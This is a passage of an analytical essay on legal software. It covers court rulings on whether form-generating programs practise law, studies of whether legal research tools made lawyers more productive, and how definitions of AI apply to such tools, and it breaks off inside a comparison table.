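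Leith's claim that there were no successes is too sweeping. The developers of JURICAS, a Dutch system that asked about a case and then gave advice, reported that over a hundred lawyers used it in their work. Timmer and Rietveld write that government agencies have used rule-based systems for decades to make large numbers of legal decisions. Leith might reply that these are not really expert systems, as he says of the British health service's online symptom checker, which he calls a simple decision tree.

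Timmer and Rietveld give two main reasons for the disappointment. The systems were expensive to keep up to date, and they worked best with fairly simple rules, such as whether someone is under 18. In 2018 they interviewed 15 people who had worked with such systems or studied them, and found that some projects were still failing because nobody had properly analysed what users needed. They also found that law firms, publishers and legal departments in the Netherlands were using more rule-based tools than before, often to draft contracts. They chose the interviewees from their own contacts, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common the tools were. They attribute the growth partly to offices now keeping their information on computers, whereas in the 1980s most legal information was still on paper.

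## When a form program counts as practising law

Every US state forbids practising law without a licence. In New York, for example, the attorney general can sue anyone who does so, and a court can impose criminal penalties. States justify the ban as protection for clients, who often cannot tell good legal advice from bad. Most companies that sell legal forms are not law firms, so they break the law if their product does a lawyer's work.

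### Blank forms and tailored documents

Courts treat the sale of blank forms as publishing. The Missouri Supreme Court considered a divorce kit of blank forms and instruction booklets in *In re Thompson* (1978). Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) explains that Missouri's statute was broad enough to cover anyone who was paid to help draw up a legal document. The court nevertheless allowed the kit, as long as the sellers gave no "personal advice as to legal remedies".

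A typist may copy a customer's answers into a form. But telling a particular customer which form to file or which defence to raise means applying the law to that person's situation, which states generally reserve for lawyers. In 2002, for instance, a New York court ruled against a paralegal who had used independent judgement to help a client fill in a form.

A program that branches on the user's answers falls between these cases. In the invented eviction example, Ben Cole's document included a clause about repairs and Ana Ruiz's did not. With a printed form, they would have had to pick the right defence themselves. A lawyer would have asked about payments and repairs and picked it for them. The program asks those questions and picks the clause without anyone at the legal aid office considering Ben's case.

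Each state defines the practice of law for itself, and federal courts usually follow the state's definition. The same program can therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Ziinet Engine

An early test came in Texas, where Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with about 100 forms. The program interviewed users to work out which form they needed, helped them complete it and adapted it to their state's law, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The committee that enforces the Texas ban on unauthorised law practice, made up of six lawyers and three other citizens, sued to stop the sales and called the program a "cyber-lawyer".

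In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled for the committee and prohibited Parsons from distributing the program. He accepted that perhaps no single feature amounted to practising law, but thought the program as a whole did more than a form book with instructions. *A self-anointed priesthood*, a column from that April, compared the ruling to the days when priests read for everyone else.

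The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. It amended the statute so that publishing or selling books, forms and software does not count as practising law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A seller that includes this statement no longer has to argue about how its program chooses a clause. After the amendment, the federal appeals court set the ruling aside.

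California had no such exemption when Jayson Reynoso went bankrupt in 2002. He paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine, whose owner was not a lawyer. Reynoso typed in his debts, income and belongings, and the program produced a full set of court forms. It also selected his exemptions, the legal rules that let a bankrupt person keep certain property. One form cited a section of the California code that Reynoso had neither typed nor chosen.

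The program inserted a statement that Reynoso had prepared the papers alone, without legal advice, and left out the fee. An official handling the bankruptcy noticed errors and asked him who had helped. The government then took the website's owner to court.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) that the owner had practised law without a licence. It relied on several features together. The website had promised services comparable to those of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", and the program had decided where each piece of information belonged, chosen the exemptions and supplied the citations. The court called this "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". It upheld fines and an order to refund customers, and barred the owner from preparing bankruptcy papers in northern California.

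The deceptive statement and the boasts make *Reynoso* a poor guide to more careful products. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit declined to say whether software alone, or another type of program, would count as practising law.

### LegalZoom and the maker of the document

LegalZoom's customers brought a harder case, because the company told them it was not a law firm. Todd Janson had paid $121.95 for a will, and two other customers had paid $249 for the papers to form a company. They sued on behalf of all LegalZoom's customers in Missouri. They complained only about documents made through its branching questionnaire, not about the blank forms it also sold.

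The facts in *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (2011), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, were largely undisputed. Lawyers from outside Missouri had written LegalZoom's templates. Employees checked each customer's answers for spelling and consistency, then checked the layout after the software had filled in the template. None of the customers who sued had spoken to anyone at LegalZoom or believed they were getting legal advice.

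In its brief, LegalZoom argued that the customer made the document. Customers picked a will from a list, as they might from the contents page of a form book. If they had no children, the software deleted the clauses about children, which the instructions in a printed kit would have told them to cross out. Two people who gave the same answers got identical documents. When one customer typed "The dogs go to Kathy Moore", exactly those words appeared in his will.

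LegalZoom also cited the Oregon State Bar, which had advised in 1994 that people who use such software tailor the documents themselves, much like readers of a self-help book. In 2005 the Oregon bar added that a seller was not practising law if customers had no human contact and the seller made that clear to them.

The Missouri judge, Nanette Laughrey, took the opposite view. A LegalZoom employee had used Missouri law to write the branching program, and Laughrey held that "it is that human input that creates the legal document". She saw little or no difference between this and a lawyer asking a client a series of questions and drafting a document from the answers. She also gave weight to the employees who checked the documents, and to advertisements promising that "LegalZoom takes over" once the customer had answered the questions.

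The employees' checks are the weakest part of this reasoning, since a typist may also correct spelling. Balasubramani, in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*, thought the line between a large set of forms and a customised one "awfully thin". He also thought the advertising had hurt LegalZoom. The US consumer regulator later took action over advertising against DoNotPay, which had called its product a robot lawyer.

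The argument about the program's author is stronger, but its strength depends on how much legal knowledge each of the program's choices requires. Leaving out a clause about children for a childless person takes no legal knowledge. LegalZoom's software also determined which of two ways to register a trademark suited the customer, which most people could not work out from a list. Everyone who gives the same answers gets the same document, so the program makes no new judgement for each customer, but its author may still have made a legal judgement in advance for all of them. The author of a printed kit does that too, but leaves readers to match the rules to their own facts.

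Laughrey refused to dismiss the case, except for the claims about patent and trademark applications, where federal law overrode Missouri's. The rest would have gone to trial, but the parties settled, and LegalZoom agreed to compensate customers and change its business model.

Settlements decided what happened in other states as well. In South Carolina, LegalZoom and its opponents agreed that its service was not the practice of law, on condition that a local lawyer approved the forms, and the state's Supreme Court endorsed the settlement in 2014. LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar reached similar terms in 2015 in a consent judgment, which is a court order that records what the parties have agreed. It said that the practice of law did not include a website that generates a document from a customer's answers, as long as LegalZoom met certain conditions:

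- customers could see the document before they paid for it;
- a lawyer licensed in North Carolina reviewed the templates;
- LegalZoom made certain disclosures to customers.

The North Carolina legislature wrote similar conditions into a statute the next year. These conditions address the risk to customers directly, without requiring anyone to decide whether the customer or the program chose a clause. But a consent judgment binds only the parties, and lawsuits continued elsewhere. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists a claim by trademark lawyers in California in 2017 and another by a customer in New Jersey in 2024.

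### Upsolve's bankruptcy program

Upsolve, a non-profit in New York, offers a free program that prepares bankruptcy forms for people who cannot afford a lawyer. Two Maryland women, Renee Peterson and Kimya Dawn Crawford, used it in 2019, and both had their debts cancelled. But the judges noticed papers in both case files describing Upsolve's help, and ordered Upsolve to show that this help was legal.

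In *In re Crawford* (2022), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland decided another dispute over exemptions. Upsolve's program chose which state's exemptions to offer based on where the user lived, so Peterson and Crawford saw only Maryland's. It then used key words to match each belonging to a section of the statute. Users could change these default choices.

Upsolve called this clerical work. It said the selection used no artificial intelligence, machine learning or language processing, and that users had to confirm they were in control. It added that the choice of section rarely mattered in practice, because the average user owned less than the total anyone may protect. The government official who oversees bankruptcy cases also saw no violation.

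The judge ruled that the program gave legal advice as soon as it used a person's circumstances to limit the options on the screen. The default choices were also legal advice, even though users could edit them. Upsolve's founder had described the residence test as a "mechanical calculation" based on where someone had lived two years earlier. But the statute refers to domicile, which means a home where the person intends to stay. A soldier posted temporarily to Maryland might live there but have a domicile elsewhere.

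The soldier example shows how the program could answer a legal question without the user noticing, and perhaps answer it wrongly. The point about limiting options is less convincing, because Maryland already bars its residents from using the federal list of exemptions that the program hid. If hiding an option counts as legal advice, almost any branching form gives legal advice, because every branch hides something. The judge did not go that far in practice. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the court cleared the vast majority of the program's functions and objected only to the exemption feature.

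A bankruptcy judge in Utah had reached the opposite result in 2004. A company without a lawyer's licence typed customers' details into a program that assigned the exemptions automatically. The judge saw little difference between this and a customer running the same program at home, and held that the company was not practising law. Other courts have focused on the person using the program. Techdirt's *Making A Will With Quicken WillMaker Is Unauthorized Practice Of Law?* describes an insurance agent whom a court found to have practised law by filling in the blanks of a will program for a client.

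### Upsolve's volunteers in New York

Upsolve's other case concerns advice given by people, but it may affect programs too. About a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts are over debt collection, and in 70 to 90 per cent of these the person sued never responds and loses automatically. The state provides a one-page tick-box form for responding, but it includes terms such as "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a South Bronx pastor, to give people free advice on which boxes to tick.

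Everyone agreed that New York's rules forbade this. Upsolve argued that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and in 2022 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing them against the programme. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, set that order aside in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It agreed that legal advice is speech, but held that the rules apply whatever the advice says, and to advisers of creditors and debtors alike. The rules therefore had to pass only a moderately strict test, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

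Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he noted that Upsolve could publish its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to raise each defence, but could not advise "a specific person about his or her individual case", where bad advice is most likely to do harm.

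If Upsolve turned the guide into a program that asked about the debt and suggested which boxes to tick, the text would still be that of the published guide, which Kaplan allows, but users would see only the parts that fit their answers. Neither court had to rule on such a program. The Maryland judge would probably have considered it legal advice, although the Oregon bar would have treated it as a book.

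Upsolve appealed. The Supreme Court had already declined to review the 2025 decision. Shapiro says in *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, that the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that such advice harms anyone, because Kaplan ruled without any such evidence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a brief in the new appeal in June 2026.

Some states have changed their rules to allow new kinds of legal service. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, which lets approved companies offer otherwise forbidden services while a regulator watches for harm. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and LegalZoom obtained a licence there that year. The position of AI chatbots is still unclear, according to Curl and colleagues. Some researchers they cite argue that the bans on unauthorised practice do not apply to chatbots, because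 a program is not a person who can exercise legal judgement.

### Work that a machine could do

In a 2015 wage dispute, the Second Circuit considered whether a lawyer's document review counted as practising law. The lawyer, David Lola, reviewed discovery documents for the law firm Skadden at $25 an hour, often for more than 40 hours a week. He sued for overtime pay, which federal law does not guarantee to people who are practising law. Lola said he was not practising law because he looked for set search terms, sorted documents into set categories and sometimes blacked out passages, all under detailed instructions.

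A lower court dismissed Lola's claim, but the Second Circuit revived it. The judges reasoned that, on his account of the job, he had exercised no legal judgement at all. Both sides had accepted at the hearing that someone who does only what a machine could do entirely is not practising law, so the judges had no need to examine that point closely. The case then settled before any court established what his work had involved.

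Taken literally, the principle in *Lola* contradicts *Reynoso*. The Ziinet program chose exemptions without human help, so under that principle choosing exemptions would not be legal work. Fewer tasks would also count as practising law as software improved. The two rulings are easier to reconcile if both depend on whether the work involved judgement. Lola's instructions left him nothing to decide, whereas Ziinet's owner charged customers for a program that decided which law protected their property.

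On that reading, the courts were asking whether someone had exercised legal judgement for another person, and the technology mattered little. The Ninth Circuit quoted the claim that Ziinet was "an expert system" as evidence of what the owner had promised customers, and did not examine whether the program chained rules together. In Maryland, Upsolve said it used no artificial intelligence, but this did not help its case. The judge there called its residence calculation legal advice, although it would take only a few lines of code. A far more sophisticated program could be lawful if it gave everyone the same general information.

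## Whether the tools made lawyers more productive

Technology-assisted review can do much of the sorting that David Lola did for Skadden. Whether such tools made lawyers as a whole more productive depends on how one measures productivity.

Productivity is the amount produced per unit of input, usually an hour of work. A chair factory can count its chairs, but a lawyer's work can be measured by how long a task takes, how many documents she produces, or what results her clients get. Curl and colleagues similarly distinguish inputs (hours, talent and tools), outputs (contracts, motions and briefs) and outcomes (disputes resolved and deals closed). Suppose a lawyer researches a motion in three hours when it used to take six. If she spends the three hours she saved on a second motion, she also produces more documents. Her client is better off only if the second motion helps to win the case or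 the bill gets smaller.

Most of the evidence on whether the tools made lawyers more productive is about time and money, because results are harder to judge. Even other lawyers often cannot tell whether a client won because of the lawyer or in spite of the lawyer.

### Timed tests in the federal courts

At least two studies examine how database search affected lawyers' productivity, both from 1977 and by Alan Sager of the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the US federal courts. Abramowicz writes in *Law's Cost Disease*, a 2025 article on the economics of legal services, that there appear to be no such studies.

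The larger study is the Federal Judicial Center's *An Evaluation of Computer Assisted Legal Research Systems for Federal Court Applications*. Between 1975 and early 1977, the center put search terminals into courthouses from Washington to San Francisco. The report leaves out the vendors' names to keep the evaluation objective, but one system searched full text and had started in Ohio, and the other searched headnotes, so they were clearly LEXIS and Westlaw. Most of the users were law clerks, who do research for judges. Users estimated that each use of LEXIS saved them about 90 minutes and each use of Westlaw about 35 minutes. For some kinds of problem, neither system seemed to save any time.

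These were the users' own guesses. Most users had not done the same research by hand, and they had presumably picked problems that suited the machine. The center therefore planned a controlled comparison in which two clerks would research the same question, one with books alone and the other with books and LEXIS, and a judge would grade both memoranda without knowing which was which. The center hoped for 250 to 300 comparisons but had received only 31 by the end of April 1976. Many judges found the comparisons too much work, and the appeal judges in Washington never agreed to take part. In most cases the judges could tell which memorandum was which, perhaps because the clerk with the computer cited newer cases.

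The Federal Judicial Center concluded that the computers saved time, but not enough to justify their cost on that ground alone. It still recommended that the courts adopt LEXIS, with 17 terminals. Users had told the Center that the computer found cases they might have missed in the books. Although the STAIRS test showed that people are poor judges of how much a search has missed, they can tell when it finds a useful case that is new to them.

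A saving on each search also adds up to little if people seldom search, and use of LEXIS varied widely among judges' clerks. One appeal judge's clerks used it about five times as much as another's. A third judge's clerks averaged a few minutes a month, while their successors the next year averaged two to three hours a month.

The second study tested a narrower task, checking that the citations in a judge's opinion were correct and that no later court had overruled the cases. In *An Evaluation of the Application of a Computerized Citation-Checking System* (Sager, 1977), a researcher took 10 hours and 45 minutes to do this by hand and 2 hours and 26 minutes by computer, less than a quarter of the time.

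Checking a citation by computer still cost more than the time it saved was worth. Sager put the saving at two minutes per citation, worth about 26 cents at a law clerk's wage of $8 an hour, while the computer check cost about 57 cents. He thought that sharing terminal connections between courts might cut the cost to 35 cents, and that practice might lower it further, but probably not below the value of the time saved.

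The two-minute figure is doubtful because the study gives inconsistent numbers for the citations the researcher checked. The text gives more than 1,442, but the table of her results adds up to 365. If she checked 365, the saving would be about 1.4 minutes per citation, worth 18 cents, and the computer would be even worse value for money.

Wages saved are only part of the benefit, however. When court staff ran 1,442 citations through the system, they found eight cases that a court had overruled, reversed or cancelled. Catching those before the judge published the opinion was probably worth more than a few minutes of a clerk's time. The cost estimate is also out of date, because $255 of the estimated $635 a month went on renting the typewriter terminal, an expense that disappeared once lawyers had computers on their desks.

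Around 1979 the Justice Department had the consultants Coopers & Lybrand compare the capabilities and costs of JURIS, LEXIS and Westlaw. The study compared the systems with one another, so it was more useful for choosing between them than for finding out how much time they saved over books.

### Prices and the cost disease

Legal work became more expensive compared with other things, although one might expect it to have become cheaper if computers had made it much more efficient. One explanation is the cost disease, an idea that the economist William Baumol developed in the 1960s, at first with William Bowen, from a study of the performing arts.

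Baumol and Bowen imagined an economy in which output per hour grows by 4 per cent a year in one industry and not at all in another. Suppose the first makes televisions and the second gives concerts. After 18 years, a television worker makes about twice as many sets an hour, so the factory can double the worker's wages without raising its prices. Four string players still need the same time to play a Schubert quartet. But musicians could take other jobs, so in the long run their pay has to rise too. A concert ticket then costs about twice as much relative to a television, even though the musicians play as well as before.

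Baumol put legal services among the industries with slow productivity growth. Abramowicz tests this with the US consumer price index, setting legal services and all items both at 100 in January 2001. By 2023 the legal services index was 22.1 per cent above the all-items index, or about 0.9 per cent a year. The legal services index covers only personal legal work. An index of the prices that legal businesses receive rose faster, and between 1997 and 2021 it increased 44.7 per cent relative to consumer prices.

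The relative price of legal services can rise even if the tools made lawyers more productive. If legal work became 1 per cent more efficient every year and the rest of the economy 2 per cent, legal services would still become relatively more expensive. The index can show that productivity grew more slowly in law than in other industries, but not how productive lawyers would have been without LEXIS.

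The index may also miss improvements altogether. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour and takes three hours to research a question, billing $600. Later she charges $300 an hour but has a database and needs only one hour, so she bills $300. The client pays half as much for the same answer, but a statistician who tracks hourly fees records a price increase of 50 per cent. Statisticians try to adjust for quality when they can, for example when a suitcase maker replaces vinyl trim with leather, but they have little information for doing this with lawyers. Abramowicz quotes a guide by Eurostat and the OECD, which says that quality changes in the legal sector "can hardly be revealed". He found little published information on how the American statisticians handle the problem.

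Abramowicz therefore looks for other signs. If technology had made trial lawyers more productive, each of them might handle more cases. Civil filings in the federal courts rose slightly between 1999 and 2022, while filings in state courts fell between 2012 and 2021. The number of lawyers kept growing, so filings per lawyer rose little, if at all. He calls this a crude measure, since many lawyers never go to court and a good lawyer may settle a dispute before anyone files a case.

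He gives more weight to the decline in trials. About 12 per cent of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962, and about 1 per cent did in 2017. Expensive trials encourage settlement. Suppose the plaintiff expects to win $100,000 and the defendant expects to lose $70,000. If a trial costs each side $10,000, the plaintiff will want at least $90,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most $80,000, so they go to court. If it costs each side $20,000, the plaintiff will want at least $80,000 and the defendant will pay up to $90,000, so they can settle. A steady rise in the cost of legal work would therefore produce a steady fall in trials.

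The argument fits the facts, but so do other explanations for the decline in trials. John Langbein attributes it to the federal rules of 1938, which gave both sides wide powers of discovery and so let them predict how a trial was likely to end. Lawyers could also have become better at resolving cases without a trial. The decline also began long before the computer. An observer was already writing about vanishing criminal trials in 1928, and the historian Lawrence Friedman dates the start of the decline to about 1800. The trend is therefore weak evidence about the effects of search software.

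Abramowicz also presents the opposing case. Lawyers widely adopted databases and word processors, which suggests that they gained something from them. But word processing mainly saved the time of secretaries, who earned less than lawyers, which limits how much money it can have saved. Both tools also seem to have brought most of their benefit when they first appeared, with only small gains from later versions. The growing stock of published decisions may itself have made lawyers more productive by settling questions that people would otherwise have fought over, although new questions may arise just as fast. Even expensive trials might help if they push people into settlements that are quicker and equally fair. Abramowicz doubts that such settlements are equally fair, because the richer or better-informed side tends to get the better deal.

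He thinks law stagnated. The prices give limited support for his view, but for the tools discussed here it is more informative to ask what share of lawyers' work they could affect.

### What large law firms billed for

Remus, a law professor, and Levy, an economist, used law firms' bills to try to find out whether the tools made lawyers more productive in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017). Companies that hire large firms often require them to enter a code for each task. A consulting firm that checks such bills for clients gave Remus and Levy its records from 2012 to early 2015. The bills for 2014 alone came to $2.31 billion.

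They sorted the tasks by how much of each they thought a computer could do, drawing on interviews with programmers and lawyers. They then assumed a saving of 85 per cent of the hours for document review in discovery, 19 per cent for tasks with a large routine part, and 5 per cent for everything else. These are the results for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers:

| Task | Share of billed hours | Assumed saving | Saving as a share of all hours |
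|---|---|---|---|
| Document review in discovery | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | 19% | 5.4% |
| Legal research | 0.5% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Drafting routine documents, checking a company before a deal, and case administration | 10.7% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Court work, legal writing, advising clients, finding facts, negotiation and the rest | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Total | 99.8% | | 13.8% |

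Remus and Levy put the total at 13 per cent and spread it over five years, because law firms are slow to adopt technology. That makes about 2.5 per cent a year. Output per hour in American business outside farming had grown by a little under 1.5 per cent a year over the previous decade, so law would have outpaced the average for those five years instead of lagging behind it, as in the cost disease.

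None of the three percentages comes from measuring lawyers, however. Remus and Levy chose 85 per cent to avoid underestimating the effect on document review. The 19 per cent comes from a study of a large bank, where better search had sped up the handling of irregular transactions, and the 5 per cent from a study of doctors who used electronic medical records. The largest entry in the last column, 5.4 per cent, depends on treating legal strategy as comparable to processing a bank's irregular transactions. If the true saving on legal strategy was 5 per cent, the total drops to 9.8. Remus and Levy present the calculation as an illustration, and it is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its total.

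Remus and Levy's figures weaken the popular idea that software mainly threatens beginners. Lawyers in their first two years spent 8.5 per cent of their billed hours on document review, while partners spent 1.1 per cent. But partners spent more time on strategy, to which Remus and Levy assigned a moderate saving. The same calculation for each rank gives savings of about 17 per cent for the newest lawyers and 12 per cent for partners, a smaller gap than the headlines implied.

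The strangest figure in the table is the 0.5 per cent of hours billed to legal research. Even the newest lawyers billed only 1.6 per cent of their time to it. Lawyers in Alberta reported 12 per cent in 1990, and the difference is too great to believe, even allowing for the different country and period.

A research director at a large firm gave Remus and Levy the likely reason. Clients dislike paying for research, so the partner who prepares the bill may move those hours to "legal analysis and strategy" or not charge for them at all. Moving them to strategy hardly affects the estimate, because it applies the same 19 per cent saving to both categories. The effect would be slightly larger if lawyers had billed research as legal writing, but moving ten percentage points from writing to research adds only 1.4 points to the total. The estimate leaves out unbilled hours, which could well be the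 ones that a database shortened most.

The invoices are also too late to show the effect of LEXIS and Westlaw. By 2012 these lawyers had used databases for their whole careers, so the figure may be low partly because the databases had already saved them time. Remus and Levy were estimating further savings, and for simplicity they assumed that none of these had happened yet.

The data leave out solo lawyers, who make up about 40 per cent of those in practice. Lawyers in small firms generally had less billable work for the tools to speed up. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Clio, a legal software company, of 40,000 of its customers. In an eight-hour day, the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work and collected payment for 1.6. Much of the remaining time went on finding clients and on administration. A program that halved the time spent on billable work would have saved little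 more than an hour a day.

### Whether lawyers lost their jobs

Remus and Levy wrote partly in response to the claim, in a 2011 *New York Times* headline, that cheaper software was replacing armies of expensive lawyers. In 2009 the 250 largest American firms had laid off 5,259 lawyers, about 4 per cent of their total. Abramowicz mentions the argument that discovery software contributed to the layoffs.

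Document review was down to 6 per cent of billed hours at the largest firms by 2012, but it is doubtful that technology-assisted review caused the fall, because firms did not use it widely until a federal judge approved it that year. By 2004, firms could hire temporary lawyers to review documents at much lower rates than their own staff, and after the financial crisis of 2008 clients insisted on such savings. Remus and Levy think the work went to cheaper workers first and to machines later, as routine work often does.

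The American Bar Association counted 1,022,462 lawyers in the United States in 2000 and 1,327,010 in 2022, an increase of 30 per cent. Hourly rates don't suggest that demand has collapsed. In 2024 the median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour, 5.1 per cent more than the year before. These figures don't contradict Remus and Levy, who calculated the hours needed for a fixed amount of work. If the amount of work grew by more than 2.5 per cent a year, firms would need more lawyers despite the savings. The bar association's count also excludes the paralegals, librarians and typists who did much of the work that computers took over, so those jobs could have disappeared without lowering it.

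Remus and Levy's estimate for legal writing is now out of date. They thought computers could not yet do this work and estimated a saving of only 5 per cent, though they warned that their method could miss a radical invention. Programs such as ChatGPT now draft briefs and memoranda.

### When both sides have the tool

Curl and colleagues argue that time saved on a task often won't benefit the client in a lawsuit, because the result depends on whether the client's lawyers do better than the other side's. If a tool lets both sides do twice as much work in an hour, neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely do less work than the other. Lawyers who charge by the hour have no financial reason to object to the extra work.

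Discovery is their main example. One side asks for documents, and the other has to search its own files at its own expense. The side asking can demand far more than it needs, and the side answering can bury a damaging letter under thousands of useless pages. One firm is said to have printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that the opposing lawyers would feel sick while reading them. The side with the higher costs usually settles on worse terms, so each side can gain by raising the other's costs.

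Computers made each document cheaper to review but also increased the number of documents. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents to review at $1 each. Software reduces the cost to 25 cents, but the company now also has email, and the other side asks for 400,000 documents. The bill is still $100,000. Judges may unintentionally add to this effect, because federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, and a request that was unreasonable at $1 a document may look reasonable at 25 cents.

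Curl and colleagues give several figures as evidence. When lawyers use discovery, it accounts for between a third and a half of the cost of a lawsuit. A group of America's 200 largest companies reported spending an average of $66 million each in 2000 and $115 million each in 2008 on cases with legal fees above $250,000. An association of defence lawyers estimated that for every page shown at a trial, the parties had handed over more than a thousand.

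The company figures fit the argument but cannot prove it. They cover the whole cost of litigation, and because they are totals per company, they may reflect more lawsuits as well as more expensive ones. They also stop in 2008, before technology-assisted review was common, so they cover the period of email and keyword search. Without the software, searching all that email might have cost far more. The thousand pages are even weaker evidence, because defence lawyers have an interest in making discovery look wasteful and any honest search for evidence covers a lot of material that turns out to be irrelevant. Curl and colleagues say the evidence is too limited for firm claims about what digitisation caused. They cite Alexandra Lahav, a law professor who thinks lawyers exaggerate the problem and wants courts to log discovery requests so that researchers can check.

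Remus and Levy heard something similar from people who ran discovery for companies and law firms. These people said software had replaced temporary lawyers in some parts of document review, but the volume of documents had grown enough to keep about as many of these lawyers employed. Curl and colleagues would predict this pattern, although the evidence for it here is the interviewees' impressions.

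Contracts have also grown longer. Merger and acquisition agreements went from an average of 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. By then, copying clauses from earlier deals took almost no effort, and each extra clause might protect a client. John Coates, who measured the increase, thinks most of it was a sensible response to new legal risks. If he is right, clients got better contracts for their money, a productivity gain that counting hours or pages would not measure.

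The argument applies only when lawyers work against an opponent, so Curl and colleagues exempt work such as estate planning. Online form programs mostly produce wills, simple company papers and uncontested court forms, which also involve no opponent, so savings there are more likely to reach the customer.

### People who would not have hired a lawyer

Remus and Levy could not say how much work online forms had taken from lawyers. LegalZoom told them that most of its customers would never have gone to a lawyer. The company had an interest in reassuring the profession, but the claim is plausible for many of its cheaper products. Lacking better evidence, Remus and Levy counted the forms under routine drafting, and added that their total would be too low if solo lawyers earned much of their living from standard documents.

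If LegalZoom was right, data on fees and prices miss most of what the forms did. Suppose 20 people in a town have wills, all from a lawyer who charges $500. A website then starts selling wills for $100, and 50 people without wills buy one. The lawyer's costs have gone up, so the same 20 clients are now charged $600. The lawyer's price has risen by 20 per cent, and the lawyer is no more productive than before. But 70 people have wills instead of 20, at an average price of about $243. If the website's wills are sound, the town is better off.

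It is hard to tell whether the documents were sound. A customer may not discover a mistake in a will, and after the customer dies it is too late to correct it. Sales figures therefore show that people wanted the forms, but not that the forms worked. Complaints are not much better evidence. Utah's regulator received only 20 in total about the companies in its sandbox, which is encouraging, but people who cannot judge legal work may not know they have reason to complain.

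Disputes that are resolved quickly are easier to assess. DoNotPay, which began as a program for contesting parking fines, had helped drivers overturn at least 160,000 tickets by 2016. Few people would pay a lawyer to fight a parking ticket, so the program took little work from lawyers. The figure does not show how many of those drivers would have won by writing their own letters.

Form programs can also help the stronger side. Between 1993 and 2013, debt collection lawsuits in the United States rose from 1.7 million to about 4 million a year. Curl and colleagues attribute the increase partly to technology that lets collectors buy up old debts and file suits cheaply. Measured by documents per hour, the collectors' lawyers became much more productive. Most of the people they sued lost by not responding, as in New York, although many of the claims had no merit. A free program that helps people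 respond, like the eviction interview described earlier, would partly offset the collectors' advantage.

User counts, such as LawHelp Interactive's, do not measure how much the program would help. A court could find out with a randomised trial, as researchers in Ireland did to test the effect of Wikipedia articles. It would send a link to the program to a randomly chosen half of the people sued for debt and compare them with the rest. It would first count how many filed a response before the deadline. It would then count how many had the claim dismissed or reduced, because a judge can still reject the defence in a response that the program completed perfectly.

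## Which definitions of AI cover these tools

Upsolve told a bankruptcy judge that its form program used no artificial intelligence, while DoNotPay called its product a robot lawyer. Upsolve was defending itself in court and DoNotPay was looking for customers, so neither had much reason to describe its product neutrally. Whether such a program was AI depends on the definition, and several of these tools count as AI under some of the usual definitions but not others.

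### Four ways to define AI

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant application, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on the subject at Dartmouth College. They wanted to make machines behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This defines AI by the task a machine does, regardless of how it does it. People still use definitions of this kind. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*, for example, describes AI as the field of computer systems for tasks that "typically require human intelligence".

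One can also define AI by technique. Bex, in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, describes two dominant approaches. In symbolic AI, a program reasons from knowledge that people have written down, for example as rules. In machine learning, a program learns patterns from large amounts of data. By this definition, a program is AI if it uses either approach, whatever its purpose. Some people count only machine learning. An American appeals judge, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls AI "a powerful machine learning technology".

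Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook since 1995, defines AI by how a program acts. It describes the field as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A percept is anything the program takes in, such as a typed question, and showing a list of cases is an action. A rational agent "acts so as to achieve the best outcome". When the outcome is uncertain, it aims for the best average across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

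Many governments based their legal definitions of AI on the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows the revised version almost word for word. The Act's definition covers a "machine-based system" that has some autonomy and pursues stated or unstated objectives. From the data it takes in, the system "infers" how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. It may adapt after its release, but does not have to.

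Almost any useful program meets most of these conditions, so whether it counts as AI depends largely on the word "infers". The OECD's 2019 version, which did not contain that word, covered machines that could "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. A website that recommends the right court form would have met that definition fairly easily.

### The verdicts

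In the table below, ranked search means the word-weighting kind that West introduced in 1992. The research assistant is a current product in which a language model runs searches, reads the cases and writes an answer. "Barely" means the program technically counts as an agent but has almost no choices to make.

| Tool | By task (Dartmouth) | By technique (symbolic or machine learning) | By rational action (Russell and Norvig) | By law (EU AI Act) |
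|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean search | No | No | Barely | No |
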